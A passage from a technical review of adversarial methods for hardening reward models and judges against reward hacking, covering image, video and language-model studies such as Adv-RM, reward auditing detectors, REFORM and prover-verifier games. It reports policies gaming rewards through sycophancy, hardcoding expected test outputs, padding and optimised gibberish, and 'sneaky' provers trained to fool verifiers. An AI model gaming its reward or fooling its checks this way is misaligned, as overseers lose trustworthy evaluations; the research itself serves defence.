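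In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried two adversarial alternatives to training an image generator against a fixed PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. When an existing method, Flow-GRPO, trained Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) against a fixed PickScore, human raters judged the new images to be of lower quality than SD3's original ones.

**Retraining the preference model.** The first version trains PickScore as a discriminator, with reference images as positives and the generator's images as negatives. It updates PickScore only when the generated images score higher on average than the references. An optimal discriminator would never rank them that way, so this rule, like GAPT's, detects when the judge has fallen behind the generator. PickScore is now both the task reward and the discriminator, and its new training loss contains no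 human preferences. The updates change only the last two layers of its image encoder, and PickScore retains its earlier knowledge only to the extent that these changes leave it intact.

**Building a discriminator from a vision model.** The second version does without PickScore. It uses DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without human labels, and keeps it frozen. A small classifier on top gives one score h to the whole image and others to randomly chosen patches, and the reward weights these 70% and 30%. The classifier trains with a hinge loss,

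max(0, 1 − h) for reference images and max(0, 1 + h) for generated ones

which stops pushing once an image is on the correct side by a margin of 1. The classifier gets ten updates for every generator update, far more than GAPT's discriminator.

Another image generator, Qwen-Image, made the reference images, so "realism" here means resemblance to that model's images rather than to photographs, and the method is partly a form of distillation.

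The first version scored 22.78 on the original PickScore, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and above SD3's 21.70. Yet raters preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70.0% of comparisons, a difference not reflected in the PickScore results. The DINOv2 version won 72.4% of comparisons with SD3 on aesthetics and 93.5% with Flow-GRPO on image quality. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning more than 70% of the time on both aspects, so the gain probably didn't come just from having better images to copy.

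The margin of error is unclear because the main text reports 12,000 human judgements and the supplement reports only 300. The supplement also reports that generated images outscored the references throughout training, which the paper itself treats as the warning sign of reward hacking.

Another of its experiments kept a task reward for legible text in the image and added a score from a fixed model for similarity to a reference image. Text accuracy was 0.91, the same as with the task reward alone, and raters preferred the images' aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Some of the benefit of a realism score may therefore come from the reference images and may not require a discriminator that keeps learning.

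### Comparing the discriminator with a KL penalty

A realism score and a KL penalty both discourage the policy from moving too far from a reference. The KL penalty compares the policy's probabilities with a fixed model's, so it needs no learned judge that the policy could fool. But it also discourages good outputs that the fixed model would rarely produce, and it helps preserve that model's faults.

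A discriminator learns from outputs and doesn't need probabilities. It can push the policy away from the starting model and towards the reference data, which a KL penalty around that model can't do. But the discriminator has to keep learning as the policy changes, and the policy can exploit its mistakes.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking in their setting. They applied the penalty both with and without the discriminator, comparing the policy with a fixed model that could see the whole melody in advance, but its weight was only 0.001. Suppose that at 50 points in a song, the policy always chooses a chord that the fixed model would have chosen half the time. The divergence is 50 · log 2, or about 35, so the penalty is only 0.035. Losing all realism can lower the adversarial reward by up to 0.69. They didn't report results for stronger KL penalties,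 so the experiment doesn't rule out that one would have worked.

Mao and colleagues found the opposite problem. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO left PickScore at 21.84, barely above SD3's 21.70, and they report that the images looked worse than those from their own method. They say a strong penalty restricts learning while a weak one fails to prevent hacking, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty mainly makes the policy stop earlier on the same curve. But Mao and colleagues report scores for only one setting of the penalty.

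### Exploits that look like real data

Real data include bad examples. Some genuine videos hardly move, for instance, so a video generator can produce nearly still videos without looking unrealistic. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, address this by adding low-quality real videos to the judge's negatives. If y⁺ is a good real video, y⁻ a poor real one and ŷ a generated one, the judge minimises

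−log σ(d(y⁺) − d(ŷ)) − 0.5 · log σ(d(y⁺) − d(y⁻))

The first part is the relativistic loss from R3GAN. The second part makes the judge rank real videos by quality, and it still provides a training signal once generated videos are indistinguishable from real ones.

This wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking. In one run, the researchers kept retraining the judge but gave the generator a fixed target score. A standard measure of motion rose from 68 to 90, then fell to 19 as the videos became almost static. Measures of consistency between frames improved because the frames hardly changed.

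Training became stable after Su and colleagues changed the generator's objective. The generator no longer gained anything from scoring above a matching real video, and an extra term pulled its internal features towards those of that video. The judge was trained the same way before and after the change, so the stability came from restraining the generator. Their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of the low-quality real videos.

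### What this means for language models

GAPT is closer to a language model than the image and video systems are, because it is a transformer that samples one token at a time and learns by PPO or GRPO. The video generator instead received gradients through its judge, and Su and colleagues note that small changes to its continuous representations can change the reward in a way that edits to text can't. GAPT's policy is still small, though, and it chooses from 2,821 chord symbols over at most 256 time steps.

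Its exploit was also easy to see in the output. A realism score should help against similar faults in text, such as repeated phrases or answers padded with apologies. It helps less with false claims in fluent prose, because human writing contains many of them. A discriminator that is given the question and a correct reference answer might learn to recognise the error, but GAPT's results suggest that it could also memorise the pairs.

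Researchers have tried parts of this arrangement with language models. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) adds a discriminator that compares the policy's answers with expert ones to existing training objectives, but the discriminator stays fixed. *Cooper* (2025) updates its reward model during training, combines it with rule-based rewards, and reports less reward hacking. Its reward model judges answers against a reference answer and doesn't score realism.

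Language models also need to improve on their reference data more often than a musical accompanist does. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are excellent and the task reward correctly gives these 1 point more than the others. By the formula for q*, the policy gives excellent answers 23% of the time when the realism weight w is 1, and 86% of the time when w is 0.25. Lowering w lets the policy surpass its references, but it equally helps an exploit that is just as common in the data and overrated by 1 point. The discriminator can't tell the two apart, so separating them requires a more accurate task reward.

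## Training reward models on the outputs that fool them

Developers can get a more accurate task reward by searching for answers that a reward model overrates and retraining the model on them. They train a generator, called the adversary, to find these answers. In a GAN, developers train the judge to get a generator, but here they want a better judge, so they can discard the adversary once the reward model is good enough.

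The difficult part is labelling what the adversary finds, because a search for high scores turns up excellent answers as well as exploits. A developer who labels them all as bad will teach the reward model to penalise good answers. In the 2016 proposal for adversarial reward functions, a human told the two apart. Researchers have since tried cheaper substitutes for human judgement, such as a stronger model's answers, scores from a second reward model, or edits that are very unlikely to improve an answer.

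### Using a stronger model's answers

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, made an early attempt with language models and reward models of 7 billion parameters. They updated the two in turn. Each round, the reward model minimised

L(GPT-4's answer above the language model's answer) + w · L(preferred answer above rejected answer)

where L is the Bradley–Terry loss. The first term works like a GAN's discriminator, with GPT-4's answers as the reference data and the language model's latest answers as negatives. The second term uses ordinary human comparisons, and its weight w keeps the reward model from forgetting them.

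They tested the reward models on human comparisons held out from training. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a preference and how often people actually had that preference:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Both terms, first round | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Both terms, third round | 67.6% | 0.031 |
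| First term only | 56.6% | 0.167 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, when the negatives were still answers from the untrained language model. Two more rounds added less than a percentage point. The improvement therefore probably came more from GPT-4's answers than from training the models against each other. The reward model in the last row learned only to separate GPT-4's answers from a weaker model's. It became much worse at predicting human preferences, and Cheng and colleagues found it too poor to use for training a language model.

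*Adversarial Preference Optimization* also compares two ways of updating the reward model. Continuing from the previous round's weights raised the calibration error to 0.093 by the third round, and the language model's training failed. Starting again from the base model each round avoided this, and several later methods also retrain from scratch. But the test comparisons were a fixed set, not optimised against the reward model, so they can't show whether it had become harder to exploit.

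### An adversary that looks for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, use a second reward model to decide which high-scoring answers are bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write answers that the reward model under attack (the target) scores highly and the second reward model scores low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adversary's reward is

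R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores below the threshold gets much less reward, so the adversary has to fool the target before it gains anything from a low score from the second model.

The weight λ makes the adversary look for bad answers and not just for disagreement. Consider one answer that both models like, though to different degrees, and another that only the target likes:

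| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Only the target likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |

With equal weights, the two answers earn the same reward, although the first is probably good. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

The full procedure goes like this:

1. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning, and save the answers that it writes along the way.
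2. Keep those that beat the threshold and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, and stop when the attack no longer works.

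They first tested the attack in a simulation like the one Gao and colleagues used, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and 8-billion-parameter targets. An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, 93% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 73% without the filter in step 2, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold.

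Next, they attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. An attack succeeded here if the target preferred the adversary's answer and an evaluator preferred the other answer in the pair. For comparison, the last column gives the success rate of a policy that simply trained against the target for three times as long as was useful:

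| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Ordinary policy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation.

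The evaluators disagree sharply about Llama-Nemotron. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversary's answers may also fool language model evaluators, which would make the 24% too low. Their rule for these evaluators was also strict, since an answer counted as worse only if the model rated it worse whichever answer came first. The human figures come from four people and 50 samples per method, so they could easily be off by ten points.

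### Does disagreement mark a bad answer?

Adv-RM labels an answer as bad if the target gives it a high score and the second model gives it a very low one. It doesn't check these labels against human judgement during training. Bukharin and colleagues tested the link between disagreement and quality in their simulation, using two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among the adversary's answers, but only −0.05 among an ordinary model's answers.

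Disagreement is therefore almost uninformative about quality until it becomes extreme. This is a reason to use it to select a small number of training examples, as Adv-RM does, rather than to penalize every answer during policy training, as some earlier methods do.

The human evaluations also support the assumption, but less fully. People judged the adversary's answer worse in 79% to 100% of cases. For the 340B model, about a fifth of the answers that Adv-RM would have labelled as bad were not clearly worse than the alternative. A reward model can tolerate some wrong labels, particularly when they are a small part of its data.

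These figures measure how many of the answers that Adv-RM finds are bad, not how many of the target's errors it finds. If both reward models overrate an answer, the adversary gets little reward for it and the filter removes it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The method depends on the two models making different mistakes, which seems to have been largely true of the published models. Llama-Nemotron served as the second model for the other two targets even though it overrates answers with nonsense embedded in them. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, and attacks on Skywork transferred only weakly. Reward models trained on the same data may share more errors.

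It also affects the stopping rule. After two rounds, the attack on the retrained reward model stopped working. The reward model may no longer have had the kind of flaw that the adversary can find, or the second model may have shared its remaining flaws.

### What retraining achieved

The more important test is whether a new policy can train against the retrained reward model for longer before its answers get worse. Bukharin and colleagues froze the final reward models, trained 8-billion-parameter policies against them, and had three other models judge the answers. With real preference data, policies trained against the Adv-RM model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. They also stayed better for longer than policies trained against the average of an ensemble of reward models, an ensemble with a penalty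 for disagreement, or a reward model trained with RRM, a method that adds answers to unrelated prompts to the training data.

Neither GAD nor GAPT tested its discriminator this way. A reward model that lasts two to three times as long is more reliable when frozen, but it still isn't safe to optimise without limit. In the simulation, where the gold score was available throughout, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one from ordinary training. The main benefit was a slower decline after the peak. A developer who already knows when to stop training would gain little from this, but that is hard to know without a gold score.

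The score on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, rose only from 83.29 to 83.99, with a gain on difficult chat questions and a small loss on easy ones. This increase may be partly due to selection, because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of a reward model to keep.

Policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs in the reward model's training data, and adding more made them worse. According to Bukharin and colleagues, the reward model probably overfits to the adversarial examples because they are too similar. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning tends to settle on one exploit and repeat it, as GAN generators do in mode collapse. Repeating the whole procedure can produce a different exploit. Two rounds gave better policies than one, which is some evidence that alternation helps, but further rounds added little.

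The method also uses about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Training one reward model took 32 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 chips and training one policy took 192, for a total of 224. Each adversarial round trains another policy and reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

### A detector inside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector to recognise when the reward model's score is wrong. Their idea is that a good answer and an exploit can get the same score for different reasons, and that the difference is visible in the reward model's internal activations. The detector is a small network that takes the 4,096 numbers in the reward model's last hidden layer and outputs A, an estimate of the probability that the answer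 is good.

In the first stage, the detector trains against a policy whose reward is

R(x, y) + 0.5 · log A(x, y)

minus a KL penalty. This policy has to find answers that score highly and also escape detection. The detector's positive examples are the preferred answers in the human preference data, and its negatives are the policy's answers, including old ones from a replay buffer. The buffer keeps only answers that got a high reward and fooled the detector, and it drops them once the detector recognises them easily. As in GAPT, the detector updates on a fixed schedule at first and later only when the policy is evading it. For extra stability, the policy trains against a slowly changing copy of the detector, which moves only 0.5% of the way towards the latest version at each update.

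The second stage freezes the detector and trains a new policy on the gated reward

R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 is reduced to 0.61 if A is 0.82, but to 0.03 if A is 0.19. This works as a penalty only when the reward is positive. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on three kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Test gaming means exploiting the visible tests of a programming problem, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on hidden tests:

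| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length, in tokens | Test gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| PPO | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| PPO with the detector | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

The detector almost eliminated the increase in sycophancy without reducing helpfulness. Test gaming was two thirds less common than with PPO alone, but still more than four times as common as before training. The hidden tests are the strongest evidence because they directly measure whether the programs work.

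**What the detector learned.** The detector's labels, like a GAN's, depend only on where an answer came from. Every answer from the evading policy is labelled an exploit, and no person or second reward model checks whether it is one. The detector could therefore succeed by recognising who wrote the answer. Beigi and colleagues used the same prompts for both classes to discourage simple shortcuts. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 known exploits, all with high rewards, the detector's average output was 0.82 for the genuine answers and 0.19 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34. But the genuine answers came from the preference data, like the detector's positive training examples, so this test can't show whether the detector recognised quality or authorship. Better evidence that it learned more than authorship is that the second policy became more helpful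 while training on the gated reward, which would have been unlikely if the detector rejected everything a policy wrote.

Detectors trained on one kind of hacking worked less well on others. Each detector was scored by the probability that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, which is 0.5 for guessing. Detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on the kind of hacking they were trained on. The detectors for sycophancy and long answers did almost as well on each other's task, at 0.75 and 0.77. Transfer between either of these and test gaming was much weaker, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62.

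The detector trained on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. Beigi and colleagues count this as meaningful transfer, but PPO with a KL penalty and no detector reached 48.5%. The second stage also includes a KL penalty, which may explain most of the reduction. The detector trained on test gaming reduced sycophancy to 54.8%, compared with 58.3% for the KL penalty alone. Training one detector on all three kinds of hacking worked nearly as well as training three separate ones, so a developer can cover several known exploits at once, but protection against an unfamiliar kind is much less certain.

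The experiments vary the size of the detector and the strength of the gate γ, but none of them removes the alternation between training the detector and training the policy. A suitable control would train the detector once, on exploits from an ordinary PPO run, and then freeze it. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much the evading policy contributed, because the improvement could come simply from having a detector trained on examples of hacking.

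The second stage tests a frozen judge against a new policy, and the judge held up throughout training. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing is safe because ordinary policy training puts less pressure on the detector than the evading policy did. The formulas only partly support this. When A rises from 0.19 to 0.82, the evading policy gains 0.73 and the new policy gains 0.57 (with a reward of 0.9 and γ = 2), so both have a strong incentive to fool the detector. The new policy also starts from the same model as the evading one, so it is likely to discover similar exploits. A policy built on a different model would be a harder test.

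### Letting the reward model guide the search

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors without training an adversary against it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that steers a language model's choice of words to search for bad answers that score too high and good answers that score too low.

To find an underrated good answer, REFORM starts with a policy that has learned to write preferred answers. At each position, it takes the most likely words under this policy and picks one that gives the text so far a low reward while keeping it fluent. The policy's training is supposed to keep the answer good, while the choice of words lowers its reward. To find an overrated bad answer, REFORM uses a policy trained on preference data with the labels swapped and picks words that raise the reward. Each answer is labeled good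 or bad according to which policy wrote it, so the label is only as reliable as that policy.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, because earlier work suggested that these pairs most influence what it learns. They kept only the variants that the reward model ranked wrongly, added them to the data with the correct ranking, and trained a new reward model from scratch. This enlarged the datasets by about 10%, whereas RRM, the method that adds answers taken from unrelated prompts, made the datasets eight times as large.

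The robustness test used another language model to alter the test answers by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting them in capitals. REFORM reduced the accuracy the reward model lost to these changes, and the published abstract gives an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Only the capitals gave slightly worse results. The changes were not copied from REFORM's training examples, so the test shows some protection against unfamiliar weaknesses. It is a fairly mild test, though, because nobody chose the changes to fool the new reward model.

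Accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward model were at least as good as those trained with the original, but the PPO runs stopped early, so they don't show how well the reward model would withstand prolonged optimisation. REFORM also searches and retrains only once, so its results are evidence that targeted examples help even without repeated rounds of search and retraining.

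### Edits that shouldn't raise a score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid most of the labelling problem by making small, usually harmful edits to existing answers. Inserting an unrelated sentence into an answer doesn't improve it, so the score shouldn't rise. The same reasoning applies to search engines, where changing a few words on an irrelevant page shouldn't move it to the top of the results. The paper therefore covers reward models together with two kinds of model that search systems use to find and rank pages.

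During training, they edit each answer y once to get a variant y′ and add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

The penalty is zero unless the edited version scores higher than the original. Some edits are simple, such as typos and duplicated words. Others swap in the words that the reward model's gradient estimates will raise the score most, so these examples change as the model does. In effect, the reward model retrains against its current weaknesses at every step, without a second model to balance against it. Another technique makes small changes directly to the numbers that represent each word.

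They then attacked 3-billion-parameter reward models by editing a rejected answer, for up to 512 steps, until it scored above the preferred one. For inserted sentences, success meant that the insertion raised the score of a good answer:

| Trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.33% |
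| Simple edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Combination | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit gave the most protection against similar edits and less against others. Even the combination, which also included the changes to the word representations, left success rates above 60% for most attacks. It did make them slower, since simple edits needed 276 steps on average instead of 98. (How much a success rate proves depends on how long the attacker may search.)

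Swaps proposed by a language model still worked 97% of the time. The training did not use this kind of edit, which may explain the lack of protection. Some of these successes may also not be reward model errors. A language model proposes words that fit the context, and over dozens of steps such words might correct a mistake in the rejected answer, which would then deserve a higher score.

Policies with 8 billion parameters showed modest but consistent gains when trained with the combined method's reward model. With the larger of two KL penalties, an AI evaluator preferred the policy trained this way in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40%. Policies trained with the combined method's reward model also stayed closer to their starting point under the same penalty. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign of less reward hacking, although they didn't track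 a gold score during training.

The strength of the adversarial training made little difference to the policies. A reward model with stronger adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out preferences than the ordinary reward model, but the policies trained with it were still better. This result, like the small change in Adv-RM's RewardBench score, suggests that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a reward model behaves under optimisation.

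### Errors outside the search

Each of these methods can repair only the kinds of error that its search can find. Tamber and colleagues' edits stay close to existing answers, REFORM picks from words to which a policy assigns high probability, and Adv-RM's adversary starts from a chat model and writes mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can also make serious errors on text outside that range. Zhang, Huo and colleagues optimised text that any reader would recognise as nonsense against a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. Text from the two versions of their attack scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts in 97.6% and 100% of cases.

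The reward model gave random nonsense an average score of −3.4, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain why the optimised nonsense averaged 33.6 and 43.8. A developer who tested the model on random nonsense would have concluded that it was safe, because the errors were too rare for that test to reveal, even though an optimiser found them.

Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, so an ordinary RLHF policy, which is trained with one, is less likely to end up writing the same kind of nonsense. If β is 0.05, the penalty cancels a 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers once the KL divergence reaches about 530, or roughly a quarter of a unit per token in a 2,000-token answer. Nonsense is so improbable under a normal language model that its divergence would be far higher, so the penalty should outweigh the reward. The penalty gives much less protection against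 fluent exploits such as padding or flattery, which a language model readily writes. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a standard reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how one retrained with Adv-RM or a similar method would have done.

Most of these methods search for bad answers to prompts from an existing dataset, but a reward model may fail mainly on requests that the dataset doesn't include. *ARES* (2026) therefore generates the prompts too, combining topics, personas, tactics and goals into requests that might expose weaknesses in both the language model and its reward model. It writes a harmful and a safe answer to each request, fine-tunes the reward model on them, and then uses the repaired reward model to train the language model. The reward model is repaired first because the language model can't learn to avoid a harmful answer from a reward model that scores it highly.

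## Judges anchored to outside labels

The methods for repairing reward models infer which answers are bad from indirect evidence, such as a second model's low score. Some tasks allow direct checks instead: a program can compare a mathematical answer with a key or run code against tests, and a person can read a sample of answers. These checks are often too slow, expensive or rigid to provide the whole reward, but they can supply labels for retraining a learned judge. The judge still learns from the policy's latest outputs, as a discriminator does, but an output counts as bad only if it fails the check.

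### Labels by origin and labels by correctness

Suppose a policy learns to solve mathematics problems from expert solutions, 95% of which are right. A discriminator labels every expert solution good and every policy solution bad. If it can recognise whether a solution is right but not who wrote it, the best discriminator gives these scores as the policy improves:

| Policy's solutions that are right | Right solution, labels by origin | Wrong solution, labels by origin | Right solution, labels by check | Wrong solution, labels by check |
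|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |

At first, right solutions score far above wrong ones, but once the policy is as accurate as the expert, the scores no longer separate the two. When the policy reaches 99% accuracy, wrong solutions score higher than right ones because, out of 100 solutions from each source, five of the six wrong ones come from the expert and are labelled "good". Positive-unlabelled learning can reduce the penalty on right solutions, but only if the developer knows how many there are.

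With an outside check, the label doesn't depend on who wrote the solution, so the policy's progress can't reverse it. The check doesn't have to be very accurate. If it accepts 63% of right solutions and 3% of wrong ones, the best judge scores right solutions 0.63 and wrong ones 0.03, however good the policy gets. Systematic errors do more damage. If the check always rejects answers written in words instead of digits, for example, the judge will learn to reject them too.

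### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used labels of this kind to train a judge against a model trained to fool it. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and were originally concerned with whether people could follow a model's reasoning. When they trained a model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

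The remedy was to train the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. The small model is the verifier. The larger one, called the prover, has two roles, and its prompt decides which one it plays. A "helpful" prover should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover should write wrong ones that do. One round of training goes like this:

1. Collect solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. A program decides which are right by comparing the final answer with an answer key.
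2. Train a new verifier from the original starting weights, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. Train the prover against this verifier with PPO, again from its original weights, assigning it each role half the time.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and start the next round.

Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds, and it serves the same purpose as a replay buffer.

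Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. If v is positive, the prover's reward is v when the solution suits its role and −v when it doesn't. A correct solution with v = 0.8 therefore gives the helpful prover a reward of 0.8 and the sneaky prover a reward of −0.8. If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either role, so whether the solution suits the prover's role affects the reward only when the solution scores above its batch average.

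This game has a more useful equilibrium than a GAN, whose discriminator ends up giving everything the same score. Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the verifier moves first, the provers respond as well as possible, and a prover can be any function. They prove that, at an equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions and rejects every wrong one. If a wrong solution got a positive score, the sneaky prover would use it. The theorem doesn't show that training two neural networks will reach such an equilibrium. It also allows the verifier to reject correct solutions that the helpful prover would never write.

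### Attacks on the frozen verifier

After each of five rounds, the researchers froze the verifier and trained new sneaky provers against it. The first attack used the reward described above. The second gave the prover the verifier's score for a wrong solution and a fixed low reward for a right one. The third trained the prover only to maximise the verifier's score, as ordinary RLHF does with a reward model.

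All three attacks needed more training steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the last round.

This is good evidence that retraining made the frozen judge harder to exploit, but it covers only a limited range of attackers because the new provers started from the same model as the ones used in training. Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete.

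The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Poorly chosen settings could also explain both failures. Verifiers much smaller than the prover probably worked only because the answer key supplied their labels.

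### When correct labels still teach style

A judge trained against an answer key can still learn shortcuts. The helpful prover writes mostly right solutions and the sneaky prover mostly wrong ones, so a verifier can do well on its training data by recognising which role wrote a solution. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small discriminator to tell the two roles apart. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last.

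With the reward that puts correctness before persuasiveness, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart, and successive verifiers did not consistently become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles adopted different styles early, so the verifier learned little about correctness. Right and wrong examples therefore need to look alike, as they do in R-AIRL.

A simpler version of the training alternated between prover and verifier without roles. The prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, and then a balanced sample of right and wrong solutions from that run was added to the verifier's training data. The prover generally collapsed later each round, and some verifiers lasted for all 8,000 steps. Retraining thus gave good protection against the same attack, ordinary reward hacking, but improved resistance to the other two attacks only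 some of the time.

### Did the solutions become easier for people to check?

In the main human study, 75 people made about 16,000 judgements of solutions under the 45-second limit. They became more accurate and faster at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

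People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which would mean the mistakes the verifier missed were subtle. This result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. The researchers also warn that the data may be flawed.

These experiments are now old, and Kirchner and colleagues already described the problems as relatively easy. Every problem also had a known correct answer. Later methods have tried to use checks that miss many right answers or can examine only one part of an output at a time.

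### Reliable positives from a strict rule

Programs that check mathematical answers often reject a right answer because of its format. *Cooper* measured this for one such program, Math-Verify, on 1,098 answers. Math-Verify accepted 345 of the 549 right answers and only 15 of the 549 wrong ones. About 96% of the answers it accepted were right, but so were 28% of those it rejected.

Cooper, which stands for co-optimising policy and reward models, uses the program's acceptances to label positives and makes its negatives another way. Each training step goes like this:

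1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question. The reward model scores each one with the question and a reference answer in view, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Math-Verify checks the 16 answers, and one that it accepts becomes the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites this answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
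4. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. If there is no valid pair, it skips the question.

The comparison included a frozen copy of the same initial reward model and a policy that used Math-Verify's verdicts as its only reward. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
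| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than before. For the Qwen policy, accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps while the reward rose to nearly 1. Cooper prevented this collapse by updating the reward model. The reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. But Cooper beat the checking program alone by only half a percentage point, so a developer with a working program would gain little from adding the learned judge.

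It is less clear why the updates help, because the negatives are altered versions of the policy's right answers rather than exploits it found. Both answers in a pair have much the same style, so the reward model can't separate them by style and probably has to rely on the result. *Cooper* attributes the stability to a reward model that adapts as the policy changes, but it did not train a new policy against the frozen final reward model to test whether that model had become more reliable.

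The reward model's accuracy on the benchmark stayed around 89.7% during training. The frozen version had scored 89.4%, and the policy had still exploited it badly.

The positives may also be less reliable on hard problems. The 96% figure comes from a test in which half the answers were right. If only 10% of a policy's answers were right and Math-Verify made errors at the same rates, about 72% of the answers it accepted would be right.

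### Checking only the most likely flaw

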